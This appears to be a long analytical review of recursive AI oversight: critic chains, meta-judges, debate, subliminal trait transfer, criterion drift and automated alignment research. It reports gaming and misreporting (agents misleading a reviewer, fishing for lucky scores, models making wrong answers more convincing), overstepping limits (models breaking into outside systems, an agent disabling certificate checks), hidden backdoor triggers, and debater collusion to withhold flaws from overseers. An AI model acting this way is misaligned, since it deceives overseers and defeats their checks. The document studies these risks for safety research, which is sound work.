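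The breakdown by input explains why progress stalled. When both inputs were right, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 almost always gave the right answer, at every level. When one was right and one was wrong, it was right 52–56% of the time, barely better than chance. When both were wrong, it gave the right answer in less than 2% of cases. Gemma's first critique followed its inputs less closely. It gave a wrong answer about a third of the time when both inputs were right, but it found the right answer in 13.6% of cases where both were wrong. By C³, that figure had fallen to 2.7%, and Gemma, like Qwen2.5, kept to whatever its inputs agreed on.

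A small calculation shows what this does to a ladder. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right, and let *b* be the chance that a critic picks the right answer when exactly one of the two is right. Suppose the two answers err independently, and the critic always accepts an answer that both share and never finds a new one. The critic is then right with probability

*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*b* = *p* + (2*b* − 1)*p*(1 − *p*).

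If *b* is one half, the second term is zero, and the critic is exactly as accurate as a single answer, however many levels follow. With Qwen's *b* of 55.5%, a level adds less than three percentage points even in the best case. Under the same assumptions, the people judging math answers in the first experiment would have needed a *b* of about 86% to improve from 66.3% to 82.5% accuracy.

Even a perfect chooser (*b* = 1) picking between two answers that are each right 66.3% of the time would reach only 88.6%, or less if the two people tended to miss the same questions. The annotators reached 93.8% at C³, probably because they found some right answers that neither of the first two people had given, which their guidelines explicitly allowed. In the terms of the repair model, people corrected some cases where everything below them was wrong, while the two models mostly chose among existing answers.

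Wen and colleagues removed that possibility in another set of tests by asking the critic only which of two responses was better. They report that recursive critique helped when a weaker model supervised a stronger one, and that the best approach depended on the relative strength of the two. Both models in the breakdown are small and several generations behind the strongest current systems, so these figures don't show the limit of what AI critics can do. More capable models might choose better when answers disagree. It is harder to tell from an average score whether they would also object when every input makes the same mistake.

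### Noticing a flaw without stating it

Recursive evaluation passes on only what critics write down, so it loses any flaw that a critic recognizes but does not state. To measure this gap, Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of choosing between a model's two answers to the same question. In the first, they kept the answer that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious flaw. If the first method picks better answers, the model's judgment contains something that its critiques leave out.

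The model was better at noticing flaws than at stating them on summaries and a logic puzzle. The reverse was true on addition and reading comprehension, where a person who checks several critiques can find a flaw that the model only guessed at. Some of the gap on summaries may be harmless. For example, the model could have learned to recognize a careless annotator's writing style and marked down the summary without knowing what was wrong with it.

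When critics detect a problem but can't state it, the effect on the levels above matters more than the cause. If two critics both rate a hospital plan as unsafe but can't explain why, the C² judge receives two critiques that don't mention the problem, and comparing them more carefully won't reveal it. The chain could pass up the critics' suspicion scores instead, but the person at the top would then have to trust a score without a reason, which the critiques were meant to avoid.

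Training can make a model report more of the errors it detects. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model solved math problems and judged its own solutions as it went. After ordinary fine-tuning on examples, it marked only 4% of its answers as wrong. Adding a reward for accurate self-criticism raised this to 21%, but 29% were actually wrong. Even if all those flags were correct, the model missed more than a quarter of its wrong answers. It improved this much because the reward could use known answers, which are unavailable for most of the work people want to supervise this way.

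In the 2022 study, two people comparing the same critiques agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared answers. This early result counts against the hypothesis, because people should agree more often about critiques if critiques are much easier to judge, although agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. The researchers also warned that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a bad one.

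### Judges of judges

Developers use models to grade other models' outputs at scale, and some now use another model, called a meta-judge, to grade those judgments. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys this work. A meta-judge usually sees the original question, the answers and the first judge's reasoning. It then scores the judgment, picks the best of several judgments, or writes its own verdict based on all of them.

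In a 2025 study by Yuran Li and others, a group of meta-judges improved precision, the share of accepted judgments that are right, by over 15% on a set of difficult judgments and by 8% compared with a single meta-judge. The method discards judgments that score below a threshold, so it can raise precision by refusing to decide hard cases. That is useful for filtering data but does not show that the meta-judges can settle those cases. The study also covered only 350 judgments. Another study, by Chiyu Ma and others, tested whether meta-judges reduce known biases. Larger and more varied groups of judges showed less preference for whichever answer comes first, but overall the meta-judges were about as consistent as single judges.

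Silva and colleagues conclude that stacking language models as judges has limited value, because the models share biases and meta-judging mostly checks whether a judgment is consistent, not whether it is true. They reviewed a small number of studies, so this is more an informed opinion than a finding. Their conclusion agrees with the breakdown of Wen's experiment, where agreement between inputs mattered far more than correctness. Some of the surveyed methods also train a judge on its own scores, which adds a risk of drift that evaluation alone does not have.

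Meta-judging can look easier than judging because the question is narrower, but this can leave the hard part of the judgment to the level below. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which one model judged explanations and a second checked whether rationales agreed. The researchers validated the second model against people, but they warn that its task was simpler than judging an explanation, so its success is no evidence that the first judge was right. Both models also came from the same family, which makes shared errors likely.

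### Critics trained for the job

The models in Wen's third experiment had no special training as critics, and later work suggests that such training helps. *ReCrit* (2026) rewards a model according to how its answer changes after feedback from a critic. It rewards correcting wrong answers and discourages changing right answers to wrong ones. A 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy after feedback rose from 38.2% to 51.5% across three benchmarks, while other training methods reached at most 41.7%. The gain came mostly from better use of feedback. But these results measure how well a model responds to criticism, which is a different task from judging someone else's critique.

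A critic can also be weaker than the model it criticizes. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), critiques from a weak model improved a stronger one. The idea is that a supervisor who can't solve or judge the whole task may still point out a useful direction for revision. The improvement depended heavily on the quality of the critiques, and the researchers filtered out the poor ones before training on them. The method therefore still required a way to tell good critiques from bad, which should be easy if the hypothesis holds.

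*PaperCritic* (2026) tests that ability more directly. It trained a model to review scientific papers, with a second model scoring whether its criticisms were sound. Replacing the second model with a lower-quality version reduced the trained reviewer's coverage of the issues in the reference reviews by 17.8 percentage points. If judging criticisms were easy, the weaker judge should have worked nearly as well.

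Adding a critic can also make results worse. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) studied an automated search for machine learning setups, where a model suggests candidates and a critic comments on them. The search keeps the best result found so far, so it tolerated random mistakes by the critic but not mistakes that consistently pushed it in one direction. Stronger critics did less harm, but no level of ability made a critic safe in every case. This is a reason to compare every critic with a control that has none, at the same budget. Critics did harm even though this search had a measured score for each candidate, which a ladder of critiques about open-ended work lacks.

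### A test with hostile critics

None of these studies settles whether judging a critique stays easier when the critic is trying to mislead the judge. Wen's annotators wrote their critiques in good faith, under guidelines that asked for clear and fair reasoning, and nobody trained a model to fool them. The risks the paper lists include adversarial outputs that bypass critique chains and false confidence in oversight. Obfuscated arguments can hide a flaw in a dishonest answer from an honest critic. A dishonest critic can also object to sound work, or approve flawed work with a convincing explanation.

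The misleading summaries from 2022 are a useful starting point for testing whether judging a critique is easier than judging the answer. People wrote each summary with a flaw meant to be hard to detect and recorded the flaw, so the researchers could check whether readers found it. Readers found the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with critiques from a model meant to help them. The test would replace that model with one trained to mislead readers.

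1. Hard tasks with answers the researchers know and the judges cannot easily check, such as long programs with planted faults, mixed with an equal number of sound ones.
2. Critics trained to make the judge choose wrongly, working in some cases against an honest critic and in others beside a second dishonest one.
3. Judges assigned at random to evaluate the answer directly, or at C², or at C³, with the same total time and the same cost in model output.
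4. Controls in which judges vote, accept the model's verdict, or spend the extra time reading the original work.
5. Several rounds, with the critics training further against the judges after each one.

The results should separate the cases where one critic is honest from those where neither is, because an average can hide a complete failure in the second group. Besides giving a final verdict, judges should say whether each critique is correct, since the hypothesis is about judging critiques. The sample would have to be much larger than Wen's. Near 85% accuracy, reliably detecting a five-point difference takes roughly 800 independent judgments per condition, or fewer if every condition uses the same questions.

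The hypothesis would pass if C² judges did better than direct judges and equal-cost votes, and kept their lead as the critics trained against them. If the lead held with one honest critic but vanished with none, recursive evaluation would work only as long as at least one critic at each level was willing to point out the flaw. If the lead shrank in each round even with an honest critic present, critics would be getting better at persuading faster than judges were getting better at judging, and adding C³ would give a dishonest critic another chance to mislead the judge.

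## Whether the assistant must be aligned, and whether alignment is passed on

Recursive reward modeling needs assistants that try to help, because a person's feedback can't correct an assistant for withholding a problem the person hasn't noticed. If the hospital's assistant raises a false objection to a plan, the manager can check it and mark it down. If the assistant leaves out a real flaw that she doesn't know about, it earns the same score as if the plan were good. Training therefore discourages invented flaws much more reliably than withheld ones.

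An assistant's average score can hide misalignment. Suppose 1,000 plans contain 200 flaws, and five of those flaws would give an AI system unapproved, lasting access to patient records. An assistant that misses five flaws at random finds 97.5% of them and has about an 88% chance of catching all five dangerous ones. A misaligned assistant with the goal of giving AI systems that access can also score 97.5% by reporting the other 195 flaws and withholding those five.

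Leike and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a second agent could look for aspects of the task that the evaluation leaves out, or that developers could wait for real-world results and use them as feedback. But a second agent with the same hidden aim would leave out the same aspects. Real-world results avoid that problem, but they may come too late.

Accurate feedback doesn't guarantee an aligned assistant. Leike and colleagues describe a "reward-result gap" between the reward that developers provide and the reward an agent seems to pursue. The gap can arise because the agent explored too little, training stopped too early, or the agent meets unfamiliar situations. Their inductive argument requires both bounded errors and aligned agents, and evidence that errors are bounded is not evidence that the agents are aligned.

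### Debate and the problem of collusion

Debate is designed to work even if the assistants aren't trying to help. The judge names one winner, so the game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss. A debater that knows of a decisive flaw in its opponent's case can win by pointing it out, even if it doesn't care about the judge. Recursive reward modeling can take a similar form if developers reward the policy when its plan survives the assistant's objection and reward the assistant when the plan doesn't. Leike and colleagues allow for the two agents to be copies of one model playing against each other in such a game.

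This replaces the need for helpful assistants with a need for assistants that don't collude. Suppose a debater gets 1 point for winning and −1 for losing, and values a harmful plan's approval at *v* points. If it exposes the plan's flaw, it wins and gets 1. If it stays quiet, it loses but the plan goes through, so it gets *v* − 1. A debater acting alone stays quiet only if *v* is greater than 2.

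The threshold is lower for two copies that alternate sides. Over many debates each wins about half the time, so their average score from the game is zero whether or not they expose flaws. If both stay quiet about harmful plans, they get the plans approved without lowering that average, so any *v* above zero makes joint silence better for both. Either could still gain in a single debate by breaking the silence.

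Training discourages joint silence, because a debater that exposes a flaw scores higher and becomes more likely to do so again. But this works only if a debater exposes such a flaw at least occasionally during training, since otherwise there is no success to reinforce. Once training stops, nothing in the game itself prevents joint silence.

Developers could make collusion harder by pairing models with different origins, or by planting flaws that a critic can't distinguish from real ones and checking whether the critic reports them. Debate tolerates misaligned debaters better than recursive reward modeling tolerates misaligned assistants, as long as the debaters' aims conflict.

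### Evidence that the predecessor helped to produce

Collusion can also run across generations. In a recursive chain, generation *k* helps write the training data for generation *k* + 1, judge its outputs and test it. Leike and colleagues list interpreting the new agent's internals as one of its predecessor's tasks. Confidence in the successor therefore rests partly on evidence from a system whose own trustworthiness was uncertain.

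Let *t* be the probability that generation *k* is trustworthy, and let *q* be the chance that a trustworthy generation *k* would give its successor a clean report. Assume the worst about an untrustworthy generation *k*: it always gives a clean report, and its successor is always untrustworthy too. After a clean report, the probability that generation *k* was trustworthy is

*tq*/(*tq* + 1 − *t*).

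Suppose the predecessor has probability *t* of being trustworthy before it reports on its successor. A clean report can't raise that probability, because an untrustworthy predecessor is at least as likely to issue a clean report as a trustworthy one. The successor can be trustworthy only if its predecessor was, so a clean report can't raise confidence in the successor above *t* either.

Suppose *t* is 90%, and a trustworthy generation produces a trustworthy successor 80% of the time. Before any test, the successor has a 72% chance of being trustworthy. Suppose also that an honest assessor clears 95% of trustworthy systems and 5% of untrustworthy ones. A clean report from the predecessor raises that chance to about 86%. The same report from an outside assessor with the same error rates raises it to 98%, because that assessor's honesty doesn't depend on the predecessor's.

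The assumption that a bad predecessor always produces a bad successor may be much too pessimistic. A successor also learns from human feedback and its own pretraining, and either might outweigh the predecessor's influence. How pessimistic the assumption is depends on how easily traits pass from one system to the next.

### Thompson's compiler

Programmers have known about a version of this problem for decades. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into the machine code that computers run. Programmers usually build each new version of a compiler with the old one. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed how a backdoor could survive this process without appearing in any source code.

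1. An attacker changes the compiler so that whenever it translates the login program, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. The attacker adds a second change, which takes effect when the compiler translates its own source code. It inserts both changes into the new compiler.
3. The attacker builds this compiler once, then deletes both changes from the source code.

The source code is now clean, but every compiler that the infected version builds from it contains the backdoor. Reading the source code more carefully won't reveal the backdoor.

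*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) applies Thompson's point to AI systems that write software. Monperrus gave an existing coding agent a 926-word specification for a coding agent, and it produced a working program. That program then produced another from the same specification, and he checked both by hand. He warns that a compromise in the underlying model's weights could spread silently into every program such agents write. Nobody can read the weights the way an engineer can read the specification in five minutes.

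The analogy overstates the danger in one respect. Thompson designed his backdoor to copy itself exactly, but a model's trait reaches a successor through training, along with everything else the successor learns, and may weaken or disappear.

In other respects the problem is worse for AI. To check a compiler for Thompson's backdoor, programmers can build it from the same source code with a second, unrelated compiler, use the result to build it again, and compare the outputs bit by bit. Monperrus also cites Camlboot, a project that rebuilt the OCaml compiler from a minimal one that people could audit. Language models have no readable source code that fixes their dispositions, and two separate training runs don't normally produce identical weights, so developers can't make an equivalent comparison. A model can also develop a harmful trait without an attacker. And Thompson's backdoor could only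 do what he had built into it, but a capable misaligned model might find new ways to get past checks that developers added later.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's trait from data that appears unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but properly formatted numbers, and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When they ask the student about its favorite animal, it sometimes shows the teacher's love of cats.

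Cloud and colleagues attributed this to a shared starting point. If teacher and student begin from the same weights, training the student on any of the teacher's outputs tends to make it more like the teacher in other ways too. They found no transfer between models that started from different weights.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that transfer occurs between different models but is usually much weaker. They used small language models from two research families, Pythia and OLMo, whose training histories are public. For each pairing, they compared students of a biased teacher with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows the share of students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did, and how much students' preferences typically shifted.

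| Teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Part of the transfer came from how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that matched only these frequencies, and the random sequences still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. A filter that looks for suspicious words or patterns would find nothing in such data.

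The strength of a teacher's preference also did not fully predict how much of it the teacher passed on. Tang and colleagues gave some teachers a favorite animal by training them on synthetic documents. When they moved the statements about the animal from the end of each document to the beginning, the teachers were about as biased, but their students picked up much less of the bias. Testing a teacher's behavior is therefore not enough to show what its students will learn, and Tang and colleagues conclude that developers also need to examine the teacher's training data.

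Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model by learning a small update to its weights, and a setting called rank limits how complex that update can be. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find transfer after fine-tuning all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA doesn't seem to be necessary for transfer, although the two groups used different models and methods.

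Even fragile transfer can be hard to test for. Nief and colleagues trained one student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, and each training example began with an instruction that called the student ChatGPT. When tested with the same instruction, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. With an instruction that called it Qwen, it mentioned wolves in 0.9%, so an auditor who used that instruction would have concluded that nothing had been passed on.

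### Traits that pass through a judge's scores

In recursive evaluation, assistants often score what the successor writes instead of writing its training data. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a trait can pass through scores alone. A student model wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge that preferred one animal scored them. The student never saw anything the judge wrote. The researchers paired each run with another that had the same starting weights but a judge with a different favorite animal, and measured whether the students' preferences moved apart.

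The researchers ran this with 48 combinations of student model, type of judge, type of text and pair of animals. Two failed a validity check, and 17 of the remaining 46 showed clear transfer in the judge's direction. When they removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, the transfer disappeared. In the word lists, judges favored strings that shared letters with their animal's name. In the number lists, each judge favored larger or smaller numbers depending on its animal.

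The effects were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several combinations the students' answers barely changed. The students had only 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. But Kim and Choi also used judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and report that these preferences also appeared in the students' answers. They detected no transfer from judges in a different model family. If that holds for larger models, developers could reduce this risk by choosing judges from a different family than the student, which should also reduce shared errors.

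### Inherited misalignment

A preference for elephants is harmless, but other experiments have used misaligned teachers. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), researchers trained students under a misaligned teacher, using responses written by a different model. The students' misalignment followed the pattern of their teacher, whichever model had written the responses. The data affected how much misalignment passed on, but not what kind. An aligned teacher could also bring misaligned students back close to the original model's alignment. The harsh assumption in the calculation above is therefore sometimes false, since an aligned supervisor, if one is available, can repair inherited misalignment.

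*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes an inherited trait that average scores would not reveal. Researchers trained a teacher to seek power only when the user's prompt contained the name Michael. They mixed number sequences the teacher had written for Michael with clean ones and trained a student on 300,000 examples. The student became misaligned when the user was Michael and almost never otherwise. It would have scored well in an evaluation on typical users, just as the assistant that withheld five flaws scored 97.5%.

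Traits can also persist in plain text. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites another and can also change how it does so. Some benchmark tasks used websites with unverified security certificates, so the improving agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after more rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark, presumably because that benchmark didn't penalize the insecure habit.

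These studies cover one or a few rounds of inheritance, mostly with planted traits and small models. None tests Christiano's idea that a nearly corrigible system would correct its successors' flaws, because these teachers weren't trying to produce a faithful successor. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), transfer is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, but recent work has also found it between different models when the training questions cover many subjects. AI developers often train a new model on broad data with help from closely related models, which are the conditions most favorable to transfer.

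### Handing alignment work to AI systems

Developers may hand over alignment research to AI as well as judging. In April 2026, Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* whether its models could help to align themselves. The main argument for trying is that alignment will fall behind if AI speeds up the work of making models more capable while people still do alignment research by hand. Human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

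The argument against giving alignment work to an assistant that may be misaligned is that a mistake in this work spreads to every later system, and the people in charge may be unable to notice it. Bowkis and others argued in 2026 that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, where flawed human judgment lets their errors pass. The disagreement is partly about which tasks to hand over. The researcher's motives matter less when its results can be reliably tested, but if people can only judge whether the work looks convincing, a misaligned researcher could persuade them of a wrong answer.

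Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a test on the easier kind of task in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten failures in small open models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users against the facts). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes and submit it for scoring on three to five benchmarks. The score was the share of the gap that the method closed between the model's original result and a perfect one. The researchers combined the benchmarks so that a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve even one of them.

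For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods selected from the leaderboard still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each and proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

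That comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods and so benefits from luck. The check for side effects was also loose. It would miss a drop of less than about 11 points on a capability test, and scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases. The study still makes a good case that AI agents can find useful fixes for failures that developers already know how to measure.

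It gives much less evidence on whether people could trust agents that had something to hide. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same approach, hoping for a lucky score, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. But the monitor was itself a Claude model, and Claude models also approved the agents' code and ran and judged the open-ended audits. If the agents were disposed to hide something, a monitor with the same disposition might not flag it, so 2.4% is better read as a minimum. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

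Another experiment was closer to a real handover between generations. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This suggests that a model can do a large part of its successor's measurable alignment training. However, Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training. They also worry that if each model trains the next, alignment could improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

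### How much of the work AI already does

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that "leads" means the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated in more than 90% of the work, but it did not work without people in any area Anthropic measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that the company based the estimate on internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so even if the ratings are honest, the figure is less certain than an outside measurement would be.

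People review very little of this activity. According to Raj, about 30,000 agents worked on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passed about 50 to people. Human reviewers therefore depend on automated systems to choose the right transcripts.

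Outside evaluators can reduce that dependence, but only as far as the company lets them. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to its employees'. In a later study, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI's help with research. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that the public version leaves out most of the evidence METR considered most useful, because Anthropic removed it to protect confidential information. METR said readers therefore had to rely on its judgment more than usual.

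### What would justify trusting a successor

The best evidence would come from assessors who have no connection to the predecessor and a known record of catching hidden flaws. Researchers can measure that record by training some models with planted traits, including traits that appear only with a particular name or instruction, and mixing them with ordinary models without telling the assessors which are which. The share of planted traits the assessors miss determines how much a clean report should raise confidence. In the earlier example, a clean report from an outside assessor who missed 5% of untrustworthy systems raised confidence from 72% to 98%. If the assessor missed half of them, it would rise only to 83%.

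Developers could also borrow the idea of the second compiler by training two versions of the successor from the same starting point. The predecessor would write data and score outputs for one, and people or an unrelated model would do so for the other. Developers couldn't compare the weights directly, but they could look for differences in behavior, as Kim and Choi did with their paired students. Differences would show what the predecessor had passed on. This would miss any trait that both versions had at the start, and training a large model twice is expensive, so developers may have to run a smaller version of the experiment.

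Successors also need testing on work where a misaligned system would have something to gain, and where people can find out afterward whether it told the truth. Good results on public benchmarks are weaker evidence because those benchmarks mostly cover failures developers already expect. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies also track whether oversight keeps pace as AI takes over more of the research, which would show whether people still have time to run such tests.

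Current audits can miss serious problems even without interference from a predecessor model. In September 2026, after its models had broken into outside organizations' systems during badly configured security tests, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for those behaviors, which should make it less likely to miss them again, but the miss rate for unfamiliar behaviors is still unknown.

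## How evaluation standards shift when evaluators train their successors

An evaluator that trains its successor passes on a standard for good work, and the successor may apply that standard a little differently. After several generations, the same score may no longer mean the same thing, which is called criterion drift. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* points out that once a system changes its own judge, its scores can rise because of the new judge alone.

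Suppose the hospital's first reward model gives the first plans an average of 60 points out of 100. A round of training produces new plans and a new reward model, which gives the new plans 80. To find out where the 20 points came from, the hospital can have the old reward model score the new plans as well. If J₁ and J₂ are the two reward models and S₁ and S₂ the two sets of plans, then

J₂(S₂) − J₁(S₁) = [J₁(S₂) − J₁(S₁)] + [J₂(S₂) − J₁(S₂)].

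The first bracket is the improvement measured by the old standard, and the second is the effect of changing the judge. If the old model scores the new plans at 62, the improvement in the plans accounts for 2 of the 20 points and the change of judge accounts for 18.

If the new model gives the old plans 78, it mostly just gives higher scores than the old model. If it gives them 65, it rates the new plans 15 points higher than the old ones, a difference almost absent from the old model's scores. It may have learned to look for a backup test or to reward something irrelevant. Comparing the two models cannot show which, because that requires information from outside the chain.

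Scores can also rise when the judge stays the same and the work gets no better. Suppose a loop scores a starting system and 99 variants, none of them actually better, and keeps a variant whenever it beats the best score so far. *Auditing the Product* shows that noise alone would lead it to accept about four changes on average. If the noise is normally distributed, the final score would exceed the first by about 2.5 standard deviations. A fresh test would show no gain on average, so developers audit the final system on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

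### Audits that share the judge's errors

A fresh set of tasks is not enough if the auditor makes the same mistakes as the judge used in development. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* describes this with a simple model. The development judge's score for a system is the system's true quality plus a systematic bias *b* plus noise. The auditor's error is

λ*b* + noise,

where λ measures how much of the judge's bias the auditor shares. If the auditor's noise averages out to zero and both scores use the same scale, the audit overstates the true gain by

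λ × (*b* at the end − *b* at the start).

Suppose the quality of the hospital's plans stays the same, but the judge's preference for detailed timetables adds 5 points to their scores at the start and 25 at the end, so the scores rise by 20 points. An audit with λ = 1 also reports a gain of 20 points, one with λ = 0.5 reports 10, and one with λ = 0 correctly reports none. When λ is near 1, auditing more plans only makes the hospital more confident in the wrong figure.

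The self-play study from the opening section, in which a judge's pass rate climbed while accuracy stayed flat, is a real case of a shared bias. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write four answers to each of a set of grade-school math problems. The same model judged the answers without seeing the correct ones, and Zhou then trained it to prefer answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou limited the model's reasoning so that it would make plenty of errors to exploit.

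The judge's pass rate rose because the model had learned to make its errors more convincing, not because the judge's standard had changed. When Zhou froze the original judge and had it score the new answers, it accepted 89% of the wrong ones, up from 65% before. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the judge's scores did not inflate and accuracy rose by three points.

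Zhou also had other judges score the same answers. Dividing the rise in each judge's acceptance of wrong answers by the rise for the training judge gives a rough estimate of λ.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After self-play | Rough λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the judge used in training) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.77 |
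| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 4B, solving the problem itself first | 1.2% | 1.0% | about 0 |

Choosing a judge from another model family helped, but much less than changing how the judge worked. A panel that accepted an answer only if its Qwen, Gemma and Llama judges all accepted it still passed 55% of the wrong answers in this run and 65% on average over three runs. Training directly against the panel raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 41% to 73% for the panel, and from 56% to 85% for a larger judge that took no part in the training.

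In the last row of the table, the judge never saw the answer it was grading. It solved the problem itself and accepted the answer only if the two matched. The model solved these problems 93% of the time, so it should rarely arrive at the same wrong answer. Hiding the answer turned out to be unnecessary as long as the judge had to write down its own answer first. On a smaller sample, a judge that did this with the answer in view accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers. When it was told to recompute the answer but didn't have to commit to one, it still accepted 72%.

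This remedy works only if the judge can do the task and the answers can be compared exactly. On programming problems, a judge with 8 billion parameters overrated the chosen programs by 38 points, and by 23 when it committed to its own solution first. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, committing first increased the overrating from 59 points to 64, because most of its own solutions were wrong. Recursive evaluation is meant for work that the judge cannot do alone, so it is often used where the remedy is weakest.

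Zhou shows that the gap between acceptance and accuracy can never exceed the policy's error rate. When the model could reason at length and got 84% of answers right, the gap was about 9 points. With a Gemma model in both roles, scores inflated in only three of five runs.

### Training the judge along with the policy

In Zhou's experiment, the original judge overrated the new answers even when it was frozen. Other methods change the judge deliberately. In 2024, Yuan and others introduced self-rewarding language models, which train on their own judgments of their own answers. Because the same model answers and judges, each round of training can change the standard as well as the answers. Tianhao Wu and others then proposed meta-rewarding, which adds a meta-judge so that the model is also trained to judge better.

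*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers posted since 2024 and classes 318 of them as work on improving evaluators. This work has grown quickly, with 82% of the 318 papers posted in 2026. The survey distinguishes systems that improve against a fixed external evaluator from systems that also change the criteria for improvement. Almost everything it covers is in the first group.

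*RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang et al., 2026) trained a judge without using correct verdicts in its reward. The judge reads a task, a response and a list of criteria, and decides whether the response meets each criterion.

1. The judge writes eight evaluations of the same response, each with its reasoning and a YES or NO for every criterion.
2. A checker, which is an exact copy of the judge, reads each evaluation and assesses whether the judge applied the criteria correctly. It gives the evaluation a score from 0 to 4.
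3. Training makes the judge more likely to write evaluations like the ones that scored above average among the eight.
4. The judge's new weights replace the checker's, so the two change together.

In an earlier design, which failed, the checker also answered YES or NO for each criterion, and the reward was the share of YES answers. The checker was a copy of the judge, so any update that made the judge more inclined to write YES did the same to the checker, and the reward could rise without the judge's evaluations improving. On a 100-point scale, the reward rose by 23 points during training, while accuracy on cases with known verdicts rose by 0.1. This is pure criterion drift, because training the judge directly loosened the standard meant to measure it.

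To fix this, Liu and colleagues changed only the form of the checker's answer, to a single score from 0 to 4. The reward then rose by 17 points and accuracy by 6. They claim only that the change closes the direct route by which a habit of writing YES turned into reward, not that it closes every shortcut.

They also expected the reward to become unreliable eventually, so they used a small set of human-verified verdicts to decide when to stop. The set covers 100 prompts with about 250 difficult criteria. A model drafted the verdicts and people checked them. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated

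V = (A + 2(1 − *e*))/3,

where A is the judge's accuracy on this set and *e* is the checker's average error as a fraction of its four-point scale. The checker's error counts double because training depends on the difference between two of its scores, and both can be wrong. The researchers kept a version of the judge from the period when V was highest.

For their main model, with 9 billion parameters, V peaked around step 130 of 200.

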